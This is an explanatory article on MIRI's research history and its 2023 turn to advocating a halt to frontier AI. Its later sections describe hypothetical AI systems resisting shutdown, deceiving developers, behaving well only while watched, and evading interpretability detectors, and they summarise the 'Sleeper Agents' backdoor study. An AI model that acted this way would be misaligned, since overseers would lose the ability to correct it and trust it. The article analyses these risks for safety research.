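# MIRI's turn from alignment research to advocating a halt to AI development, 2023 to 2024

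## What MIRI is and how its strategy changed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. Founded in 2000, it was one of the first organisations to treat the safety of very capable AI as a technical research problem. From 2013 its main work was mathematical research. In 2023 its leaders concluded that safety research, both their own and the rest of the field's, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and MIRI shifted its main effort to persuading governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. It announced the change in January 2024.

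Alignment is the research problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gave MIRI's reason for thinking this hard. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a very capable system whose goals were slightly wrong would have an incentive to deceive its operators and resist correction. That worry applies most to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly every such task. Companies are trying to build both. Those that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier developers, and MIRI is not one of them.

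### Changes of strategy before 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original aim was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, according to MIRI's January 2024 announcement. Yudkowsky later examined that assumption, decided it was completely wrong, and by about 2003 had turned the institute towards what it called the "Friendly AI problem". The word "alignment" came into use for this problem more than a decade later.

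Between about 2006 and 2012 the institute mostly built communities. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI that grew into LessWrong, a community blog that is still a main venue for arguments about AI risk. The institute also co-founded and organised the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI, robotics and related subjects, according to MIRI's own timeline.

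MIRI (2013) announced another change of direction, saying it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to mathematics. It had already taken its present name, moved its rationality courses into a separate organisation and passed the Summit to Singularity University. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much. Two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, were taking up that work with a prestige MIRI could not match. Few people could do research on AI strategy well, and academics often rejected its assumptions. MIRI argued that mathematicians, by contrast, could work on a clearly stated problem without caring whether it mattered for the future of humanity. It supported this last point with an anecdote about the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who had commented on a draft result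 within hours of MIRI posting it.

Under the new plan, MIRI produced roughly as much public-facing research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined, according to its *2013 in Review*. In June 2014, MIRI cut outreach again in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan*, leaving most of it to the university centres, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

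MIRI's 2023 decision was close to the opposite of the one it had made ten years before. MIRI's view is that an organisation should keep its mission and very little else, and should drop a strategy that turns out to be wrong, though a critic could call the change inconsistent.

### Agent Foundations and logical induction

The mathematical research MIRI began in 2013 is called Agent Foundations. It concerns how an ideal reasoner would think and decide if it were part of the world it was reasoning about. MIRI published an agenda for this work in December 2014 and gave the agenda its current title in 2016, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

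Soares and Fallenstein argued that good behaviour in tests is weak grounds for trusting a system more capable than its designers, because such a system will find plans that no test anticipated. They wanted a formal account of why it should behave well, and they compared the situation to early computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No machine can complete that search, but programmers can use the description to understand what a practical shortcut should approximate. General reasoning had no equivalent description. Their agenda listed the problems where one was missing, such as how to define the best available action and how a system could justifiably trust a successor smarter than itself.

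Another item on the list was uncertainty about mathematics. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) introduced the subject to readers of a mathematics blog by asking them for the 10^100th digit of π. The definition of π fixes the digit, so neither observation nor chance is involved. Yet a sensible person who has not computed it will give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%. The problem is to explain why that answer is sensible and how such probabilities should change as one thinks longer.

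Ordinary probability theory cannot explain uncertainty about mathematical statements that one has not yet worked out. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Suppose B is the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and B is true. In logic, every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B, and anyone who obeys the law must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory in effect assumes a reasoner who has already worked out all the consequences of what they know. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) used this example in *Logical Induction* to set up the problem and offered what they called a partial solution.

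MIRI's logical induction method treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which anyone may buy or sell that share on a given day. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the reasoner has to set good prices before the proofs arrive. Prices are good if they meet the logical induction criterion, which requires, roughly, that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits against them while risking only a limited loss.

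Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents as n grew, and nobody had a quick way to predict the digits. A trader could sell these shares indefinitely, a few at a time, and would have to pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average gain of 40 cents a share. Prices that satisfy the criterion therefore have to approach 10 cents. A similar argument applies to logically related claims. If "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" together cost more than $1, a trader can profit by selling both, since at most one will pay out. The two prices must therefore come to total at most about $1, often long before anyone can run the program to the end.

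Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. For any single trader, there are prices at which that trader would not trade. The algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and looks for prices that the supertrader cannot exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues also derived from the criterion ten further properties that people had proposed as marks of good reasoning about logic. One is that the reasoner comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without the paradoxes that self-reference usually causes.

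Garrabrant and colleagues described the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and has no way to select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

MIRI still thought it relevant to alignment, because a real reasoner is in this position nearly all the time. An AI system that weighs the consequences of a plan, or predicts what a piece of software will do, usually has to guess at things that follow from what it already knows. Soares and Fallenstein argued that designers who want to rely on such guesses first need to know what reliable guessing would be. In its September 2016 announcement of the result, *New paper* (2016), MIRI also described a more specific use, in an AI that learns what people want by watching them. If a chess player makes a losing move, the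 AI should not infer that the player wanted to lose. It needs a model of people as reasoners who have not worked out everything that follows from their beliefs, and MIRI hoped logical induction might supply an idealised version of that model.

This was a hope about later research. Two years later, MIRI called logical inductors an interesting hint about how probabilistic reasoning in mathematics works, but not a full answer. It also explained that the purpose of the Agent Foundations problems was "deconfusion", its word for research meant to let people think about a topic without talking nonsense. They were never supposed to yield a design for a safe AI directly. That is a coherent reason to do the work, but getting from the theorem to any system that a company might train would have required much more research, and the time to do it.

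In July 2016, MIRI assigned about half of its research time to a second agenda (*New paper*, 2016), which dealt with machine learning, the technique frontier developers use to train systems on data. In 2017 it added a programme that involved more engineering. This stopped being its main effort at the end of 2020, but MIRI continued to support it on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

### The change of 2023 and its announcement

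| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | MIRI begins a new programme of alignment research alongside Agent Foundations |
| December 2020 | Nate Soares, then MIRI's leader, writes that the 2017 programme has "largely failed" |
| During 2023 | MIRI changes its strategy and begins to put policy and communications first |
| 4 January 2024 | MIRI announces the new strategy |
| 29 May 2024 | MIRI publishes its communications strategy, with the stated aim of shutting down frontier AI development worldwide |

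MIRI changed its strategy during 2023, though people often date the change to January 2024, when it was announced. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the previous autumn, wrote in the announcement that the shift had happened "in 2023". In March of that year, Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, joined around the middle of the year or a little before, and Bourgon went to a United States Senate forum on AI risk in December. No single day marks the decision. The *TIME* article was both an early part of the change and a cause of it, since the favourable reaction was among the things that persuaded MIRI to do more of the same.

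The announcement set out three objectives, in this order: policy, communications and research. In policy, MIRI wanted to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless people. In communications, it would explain its view of the danger to a broad audience and help make the subject normal to discuss. MIRI described this as support for the policy objective. In research, it would continue some alignment work, though with less hope that this could succeed unless policy gave the field more time, and would add research to support the other two objectives.

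In January, Bourgon wrote that policy and communications would "likely" be a higher priority than research. In its strategy of 29 May, MIRI dropped the qualifier and said it had "pivoted" to put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. (Technical governance is research on how rules for AI could be measured, verified and enforced.) Harlan Stewart, who had just joined the communications team, also called the change a "strategy pivot" in the first MIRI newsletter since 2022, while noting that the institute still supported several technical research programmes. Alignment research was no longer MIRI's main work, but MIRI did not close it down at that point.

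### Pivots and promised pivots

Here, a "pivot" is a change in an organisation's main line of work, made because the organisation no longer expects the old one to succeed. This is narrower than the business usage, which can cover almost any new plan. MIRI's change in 2023 was clearly a pivot. Its turn in 2013 was not, because MIRI thought others were handling outreach well enough and that mathematics was a better use of its own effort. The turn of about 2003 is harder to classify, because Yudkowsky had stopped believing that success at the original project would be good at all.

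A promised pivot is an organisation's written commitment to change course if a stated condition is met. Some frontier developers have published such commitments, saying in varying terms that they would change what they do if alignment proved too difficult or the danger too great. MIRI reached a similar conclusion about its own field and acted on it, which makes it a useful comparison. Its case shows that even a willing organisation can be slow to act, since three years passed between Soares's admission of failure and the announcement of a new strategy.

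The comparison with a frontier developer is imperfect because MIRI gave up a research programme but almost no revenue when it changed course. It had told its donors in 2014 that its work had little near-term commercial relevance. A frontier developer that stopped building more capable models would give up the centre of its business, so it would have a far stronger incentive to decide that the condition for stopping had not yet been met.

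## The research programme MIRI began in 2017 and gave up in 2020

The programme that Soares judged a failure in December 2020 was an attempt to find a different way of building AI. Nearly all of today's leading systems learn by gradient descent. Such a model contains a great many adjustable values, which start out more or less random. During training, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and works out for each value whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error. It then shifts every value slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats this many times. The finished model may be very capable, but nobody has written down the procedure it follows, and it is difficult to recover that procedure from the values.

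MIRI feared that training by gradient descent could produce a very capable system with goals nobody had intended. In a November 2018 update, it compared this risk to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped genes to spread, yet it produced people who like ice cream and use birth control, because human desires tended to help spread genes only in the conditions where humans evolved. Likewise, a system could do well in training while pursuing something other than what its developers wanted.

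### A replacement for gradient descent

In a fundraising appeal a year earlier, MIRI (2017) had said it thought the method of construction mattered because it did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them, at least not without delays of several years. Developers would have to choose a design early on that they could understand, and know which part of the system was working on which problem. MIRI compared this with secure software, whose designers can explain simply why it has no unforeseen weaknesses.

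The new research had three themes. The most ambitious was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" (roughly, the search for whatever scores best by some measure). MIRI wanted these foundations to be as broadly useful as gradient descent, but transparent and alignable from the start. It also looked for parts of thinking that a machine could carry out in a form people could follow, without returning to early AI programs built on hand-written symbols and rules. Finally, it planned experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computer environment.

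MIRI was not trying to outperform machine learning at tasks it already handled. It wrote that its methods would not be recognising cats in pictures any time soon, and guessed that most outsiders would find the work academically interesting but of no practical use. It hoped to share what it learned with the leading developers. But even if the research had succeeded, MIRI would have had difficulty persuading a company to choose an unfamiliar method over one that already worked.

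The programme also needed different people from Agent Foundations, which had depended on a rare kind of mathematician. The new work involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, and MIRI believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could speed it up. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language built mostly around mathematical functions. Haskell's compiler checks that the pieces of a program fit together before it runs, and MIRI's researchers often thought about their code in terms of type theory, the branch of mathematics behind such checks. Part of the attraction for MIRI was clear feedback, since code either passes the check or fails. The check can catch many mistakes, but it cannot show that a program captures what people mean by alignment.

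### Deconfusion

Like Agent Foundations, the programme aimed at deconfusion, which MIRI explained with the example of infinity. A ten-year-old hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and asks what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to show that 8 = 0. According to MIRI, the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. Later mathematicians, above all Georg Cantor, worked out that two infinite collections are the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. In this sense, adding eight items to an endless list does not change its size. Subtracting one infinite size from another has no single answer, so the subtraction that gave 8 = 0 is invalid.

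Soares wrote that at twenty he was not as good a mathematician as Cantor or the best mathematicians of 1700, but he no longer had this confusion because he had learned their successors' concepts. This was central to MIRI's plan, because it meant a small group could do the difficult thinking and everyone else could learn the result quickly. MIRI's other example was electricity and magnetism. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations that anyone with the training could use.

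MIRI thought that the concepts needed for alignment were still at Faraday's stage, or earlier. Intuitively, nobody needs to worry about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, taking over the world, because it reasons only about a Go board. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world instead, but it is hard to say what that means. It cannot require an accurate picture of reality, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well about the world while believing that spirits filled the forest. MIRI could not say exactly why the hunter-gatherers' picture counts as a model of the world and a chessboard does not, and took this as a sign that nobody had yet stated the alignment problem precisely.

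Some of the confusion may have been MIRI's own. In a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), the LessWrong post that linked to the update, John Maxwell pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest point of a function, as gradient descent tries to do, and for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common. MIRI would have agreed that the word was a problem, since Soares admitted that he had to take care to avoid nonsense when defining it.

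Progress in deconfusion is hard to measure. Mathematicians can check a proof about infinite sets, but MIRI conceded that the evidence for its progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

### Research kept private by default

In 2018 MIRI also adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to bring a specific safety benefit.

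One reason was that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI gave two contrasting examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and if insights about alignment were like this, MIRI would want to publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though a programmer can build a system that recognises images without thinking much about probability. If MIRI's results were like probability theory, publishing them could bring forward the danger they were supposed to prevent. MIRI thought it nearly impossible to know in advance which kind of result it had.

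Several researchers reported that this worry made them shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats where nobody expected to share anything. Keeping work private also saved them time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, who MIRI believed would get little from them.

MIRI acknowledged that the argument from dangerous insights was weaker if AGI was close. New theory would then have little time to influence how companies built AI, and MIRI's work would matter mainly if it applied directly to systems based on deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and Soares was unwilling to adopt a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

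MIRI expected secrecy to make recruitment, fundraising and collaboration harder, and to deprive it of feedback from researchers elsewhere. Readers of Bensinger's post raised similar objections. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. Donald Hobson was concerned about young people who might join MIRI in five years and would want to study its current work first, and suggested posting even rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. Others defended the policy. Ben Pace thought it very bad for building a research field but sensible for a group that cared only about making progress itself, and David Manheim said that biosecurity researchers faced the same problem.

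Secrecy soon made MIRI's work harder to assess, including the Agent Foundations research that continued alongside the new programme. Scott Garrabrant, who led that research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each of five areas in 2018. In its review of the year, MIRI (2019) reported that its published work matched his predictions in two areas and fell short in three. MIRI warned against reading this as a measure of its overall progress, since more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. For the same reason, it made no new predictions for 2019.

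The secrecy did more harm once the programme had failed. Other researchers can learn from a published failure which ideas to avoid or repair, but MIRI's announcement in December 2020 contained no technical account of what its researchers had built, what they had expected it to do or where it went wrong. TurnTrout's complaint about duplicated insights therefore applies to mistakes as well. MIRI may have had a good reason to stay silent, because a method that fails to produce an alignable system could still contain ideas that make AI more powerful. Without a technical account, outsiders cannot check whether MIRI's method did.

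### From confidence to "largely failed"

Benya Fallenstein began an earlier version of the work around 2015, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would lead anywhere. MIRI's 2017 appeal was cautious and reminded donors that most experiments do not work. By November 2018 MIRI was more confident, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of its staff hoped the research might eventually open a way to attack every basic problem of alignment, at least for AI systems with limited tasks.

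MIRI largely got the money and staff it had hoped for. In 2017 it set a goal of hiring around ten researchers in two years, most of them software engineers. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth, due to start in February, would bring the research team to 20. The new hires included Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer. MIRI (2019) said donors had helped it double the team, and that it planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

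| Year | MIRI's forecast late in the previous year | Actual spending | MIRI's verdict on the new research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million | Just over $3.75 million | "Steady and significant", but significantly slower than it would have liked |
| 2019 | $4.8 million | About $6 million | Steady, but slower than expected, with disappointing results |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | Slightly above $7.4 million | "Largely failed" |

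These figures cover the whole institute, which spent roughly $17 million over the three years. MIRI did not publish a separate figure for the programme. The forecast for 2019 comes from MIRI (2018), which raised it from the $3.5 million in the 2017 appeal because donors had given more than expected. Much of the extra money in 2018 went on recruitment and a new office. In 2020 the main unplanned expense was moving staff out of Berkeley during the COVID-19 pandemic.

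MIRI's largest institutional funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that had once had serious doubts about the institute. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it had limited its 2016 grant to $500,000 because MIRI's approach had not convinced it and it found the technical quality of the research hard to judge. It now recommended $3.75 million over three years. In 2019 it granted a further $2,652,500 over two years, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant to date, of $7,703,750 over two years. With money still to come from the 2019 grant, this would cover about 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

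Small donors gave less readily. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that the December 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. Total funding still grew during the years of secrecy, so a shortage of money cannot explain why the research failed.

In its review of 2018, MIRI put the programme's slow pace down partly to the usual difficulties of software development. In December 2019 Soares reported "a sense of steady progress" and said that each week had left him a little less confused than the one before. As an example of this kind of progress, he described noticing that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and precedence, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. But he was disappointed by how much time he had spent sorting out his own concepts. He had expected more exciting results by then, and still expected them "reasonably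 soon".

A year later, in the December 2020 update, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In its newsletter, MIRI said more mildly that it had made less concrete progress than expected. Some of the researchers left, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to try to rescue the programme. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, preferring to make its case to donors once it had firmer plans. MIRI (2024) later wrote that it had begun to scale back its alignment research in general in late 2020 and 2021.

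This outcome seems to weaken two of MIRI's earlier beliefs. MIRI had expected more engineers to speed up progress, but the team doubled and the important results did not come. It had also taken a growing sense of clarity as a sign that results were on the way. Soares had that sense for most of 2019, but MIRI gave up the programme in 2020.

### Soares's explanation and the deadline

Soares said he did not know whether the cause was poor execution by MIRI, the inherent difficulty of the subject, or a flaw in the theory behind the work.

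The reason the programme failed matters to anyone thinking of trying again. If MIRI's execution was at fault, a better team might succeed with the same ideas. If the subject is very hard, the ideas might be sound but need decades. If the theory was wrong, more time and better engineers would not help. MIRI still had some hope for the theory, which is why it allowed the rescue attempts. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Bensinger's post, gave a reason to suspect that the subject itself was the difficulty. He argued that any system that can recognise a cat will be very complicated, whatever method produces it, and that a new foundation could at best arrange that complexity into pieces that people find easier to understand. Because the research is private, outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI ran into this problem.

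Soares explained why MIRI stopped without settling the question. Alignment results are useful only if they arrive before somebody builds AGI, so a project should be judged by its chance of succeeding in time, which may be far lower than its chance of ever succeeding. If AGI arrives in fifteen years, a project with only a 5% chance of working within ten years is a better use of the same people than one that is almost certain to work after thirty. Soares concluded that when work goes slowly enough, researchers should give it up and look for something with "a real chance" of putting the first AGI systems on alignable foundations.

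The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on an estimate of when AGI will arrive, which MIRI did not give in the update. It is also hard to apply to basic research, which is often slow for years before it produces anything. Soares had written in December 2019 that years can pass between sizeable results, and a group that abandons every project during its slow period will never finish one. The argument also supports changing projects only if there is a better one, and at the end of 2020 MIRI had no replacement. It was considering whether to house a wider range of approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry some of its old theory forward in another form.

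Stopping was probably still the right decision given what MIRI believed. Its leaders knew the research better than anyone, had strong reasons to want it to succeed, and had already seen it fall short of their hopes for 2019. MIRI also noted that trying to rescue the programme would take time away from looking for something better.

### What the failure is evidence of

The programme's failure is weak evidence that alignment itself is close to impossible. MIRI deliberately avoided gradient descent, the method companies use to build today's models, and said in 2018 that it was not particularly focused on deep neural networks. Its researchers were trying to replace the usual way of making AI, so their failure provides little direct evidence about whether developers can align systems made in the usual way.

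The failure suggests that a replacement for gradient descent is hard to find, since a well-funded group of capable people spent about three years looking and lost hope. But they were few compared with the thousands of researchers who have improved gradient descent, and nobody outside MIRI can tell how good the attempt was. Because three possible causes of the failure remain open, it should lower hopes for this kind of research somewhat, without ruling it out.

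How much the programme's failure matters for alignment depends on whether developers can align most kinds of AGI after the fact. MIRI thought in 2017, before the programme started, that they could not. If that is right, an alternative to gradient descent was one of the few routes to safe AGI, and losing it was a serious setback. The loss is much smaller for someone who thinks that developers can make ordinary neural networks safe. The failure cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides could have expected it.

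In its December 2020 update, MIRI said that its research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and that losing confidence in their own approach had not made the others look any better. This is reasonable, since the failure of one plan does not make another more likely to work. MIRI had also been pessimistic before its own approach failed. In 2018 it argued that researchers could make the kinds of systems that existed then much more robust and still find an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align in practice.

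MIRI's mistake in 2018 was to be too hopeful about its own research. A critic could fairly say that this should make MIRI less sure of its judgement of everyone else's research, but it gives MIRI no obvious reason to be more hopeful about that research.

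## Why MIRI concluded that alignment would not be solved in time

MIRI could have responded to the failure of its own programme by backing other people's research. It did not, because its leaders believed that the whole field would run out of time. Yudkowsky gave the longest version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points that he himself called poorly organised. Soares developed one part of it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), and MIRI later restated the case for newcomers in *The Problem* (2025). The argument they share has four premises:

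1. AGI may be only a few years away.
2. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
3. The first serious failure of a sufficiently capable system may kill everyone, so nobody would get a second attempt.
4. Most alignment research avoids the central difficulty, and so is not on course to solve it.

If all four are true, researchers will probably not have solved alignment by the time somebody builds a system dangerous enough to need it.

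Yudkowsky thought alignment could be solved with the right methods. He wrote that if a textbook from a hundred years in the future arrived today, people could probably use its methods to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared the present to the early decades of neural networks, when researchers mostly used a complicated function, the sigmoid, to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds. The sigmoid worked badly in networks with many layers. A much simpler rule, which outputs either zero or the input, whichever is larger, works far better, but researchers took decades to find it and show its value. Yudkowsky feared that developers would similarly have to build the first dangerous AI before anyone had found the simple methods that work well.

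His standard of success was also low. He said he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### How near AGI might be

In the fall of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one researcher who said 52. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. These staff now found it more plausible that somebody could build AGI with few or no new algorithms.

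The poll suggests what deadline MIRI had in mind, but it is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, since it covers a small group of people who had joined MIRI partly out of worry about AI. In 2025 MIRI wrote that it could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

MIRI also expected superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, took three days to go from random play to beating any human. Once an AI could do the work of the best scientists, developers could run it faster and in more copies, and it could help design its successor. Researchers would then have little time to study systems about as capable as people before much more capable ones arrived.

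Yudkowsky thought the leading developer could not solve the problem by waiting, because AI chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better methods, which brings AGI within reach of more and more groups. He guessed that two years after the leader became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Even if all the largest companies held back, they would only postpone the deadline for solving alignment, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

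### Why training might not produce the intended goals

MIRI divides the problem of giving an AI system a goal into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that a very capable system could pursue without causing a disaster. Inner alignment means getting the chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, because choosing the right goal does not help developers who cannot get it into the system.

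The difficulty is that gradient descent adjusts a model to improve its outputs on the training examples, and many different goals can lead to the same outputs. A model trained on people's ratings of its answers could learn to give true answers, or to give answers that the raters like. Both goals lead to the same ratings while the raters can tell what is true, so the training cannot separate them. But pleasing the raters leads to higher ratings where they make mistakes. Yudkowsky pointed out that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a model which learned perfectly from their ratings would learn the errors too.

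Soares argued that the alignment problem would become critical at a moment he called the "sharp left turn". He predicted that an AI system's abilities would at that point begin to work well far outside the situations it had trained in, so that it could master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific practice. He expected that its good behaviour would not carry over in the same way.

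He illustrated this with an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains its AI systems in video games and simulations. The staff teach a system to follow goals they describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training goes well, so they decide that alignment is easy. Then the system suddenly becomes much more capable. What it has learned about accurate reasoning still works in new situations, but its training to accept shutdown does not. It starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives the staff when that helps.

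Soares and Yudkowsky gave the same reason for expecting this difference. A system with a false belief about the world makes wrong predictions, and training corrects these errors whatever the system is trying to achieve. Many kinds of training therefore push a system toward the same general reasoning skills, but not toward the goals its developers want, because a system can reason equally well in pursuit of almost any goal.

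Both men thought that a willingness to accept shutdown was especially fragile, because a system cannot pursue its goal once people switch it off. Yudkowsky compared training for it to teaching a machine arithmetic and then insisting that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the training problems, but it conflicts with everything else the machine has learned. MIRI had tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down but would not actively try to get itself shut down.

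Their main evidence was a comparison with human evolution, which MIRI had already used in 2018. Evolution was the only case they knew of in which a process like training had produced general intelligence. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that any successful alignment method will rely on some difference between evolution and AI development, so the comparison cannot rule out every method. Another noted that some AI systems learn a picture of the world, a goal and a plan separately, whereas evolution selects behaviour directly. This commenter thought the separation should help alignment carry over to new situations, though not nearly enough to solve the problem.

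The first commenter also asked why an AI would become good at science and good at pursuing its own goals at about the same time. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, but someone who knew this before the industrial revolution would have been wrong to predict that people with vast amounts of energy would soon make vast amounts of matter. Similarly, two abilities could share a structure but develop at very different times. If scientific ability came first, researchers might have time to use it on alignment.

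*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over to new situations further than capabilities do. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. Supervision plausibly matters a great deal because people can correct a closely watched system when it first encounters an unfamiliar situation.

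### Why there might be no second attempt

Engineers usually make a new technology reliable by learning from its failures. Yudkowsky argued that this stops working at the "first critical try", the first time people run a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Researchers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but those lessons have to hold for a system more capable than any they have tested.

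MIRI gave a reason to doubt that an AI system that behaves well in tests would still behave well once it could take control. Suppose you test whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. You would learn nothing, because a person who meant to abuse real power could play the game fairly. An AI system that has no real chance of taking control might likewise behave well whatever its goals are.

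Some problems may also appear too late to study. Yudkowsky's example was a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the typical alignment problem, about half of the others will appear after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and create realistic versions of them.

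Researchers have already observed deception in systems too weak to be very dangerous. MIRI cited "Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 Anthropic paper in which a model given secret instructions in training concealed them during evaluations. The model also tried, incompetently, to work out when lying to its evaluators would get it released. MIRI worried that people would dismiss the behaviour because of the incompetence. But the experiment is also some evidence against MIRI's conclusion, because it shows that researchers can study at least one of the feared problems in advance.

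Yudkowsky did not think that better tools for reading a model's internals would solve the problem. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding dangerous thoughts in it, they may get a model with fewer such thoughts, or one whose dangerous thoughts are harder to detect. Even a reliable detector would not show them how to build a safe system.

He also did not think that developers could avoid the danger by building only weak systems, because a less careful group would later build a stronger one. He believed that the first group with AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example, which he said he did not recommend, was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Any system able to do that would itself be dangerous. Whether stopping other projects requires AGI is open to question,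 because governments might be able to do it without AGI. MIRI itself came to put more hope in that possibility in 2023.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who pioneered training AI from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers had to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. In his view, the lack of a second attempt was a bigger problem for institutions, which could build AGI without having solved alignment, than for the science.

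MIRI holds that experiments on weaker systems would need a theory to connect them to the behaviour of a superintelligence. Nobody is close to having such a theory, and researchers could fully test it only once. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much the first dangerous system differs from the last safe one, and so on how quickly AI improves at that stage. One commenter on *The Problem* roughly estimated that three years of work on nearly human-level AGI would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

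### Why MIRI expected little from other researchers

Soares was pessimistic because "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits", by which he mainly meant keeping a system aligned through the sharp left turn. He said it was "flatly false" that his pessimism came from thinking alignment extraordinarily difficult. He regarded it as a fairly normal scientific problem, although people would have to master it before they had spent much time working with AGI. In a follow-up post, he went through a range of current research proposals to explain why he thought the sharp left turn was neglected, and picked out some that he found promising.

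Yudkowsky blamed incentives, arguing that researchers could win funding by choosing problems on which they could appear to succeed, so they had little reason to attempt something harder and fail. He also thought that the field could not recognise real progress, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He did not expect hiring famous scientists to help much, because they had usually proved themselves in subjects where good and bad results are easy to tell apart.

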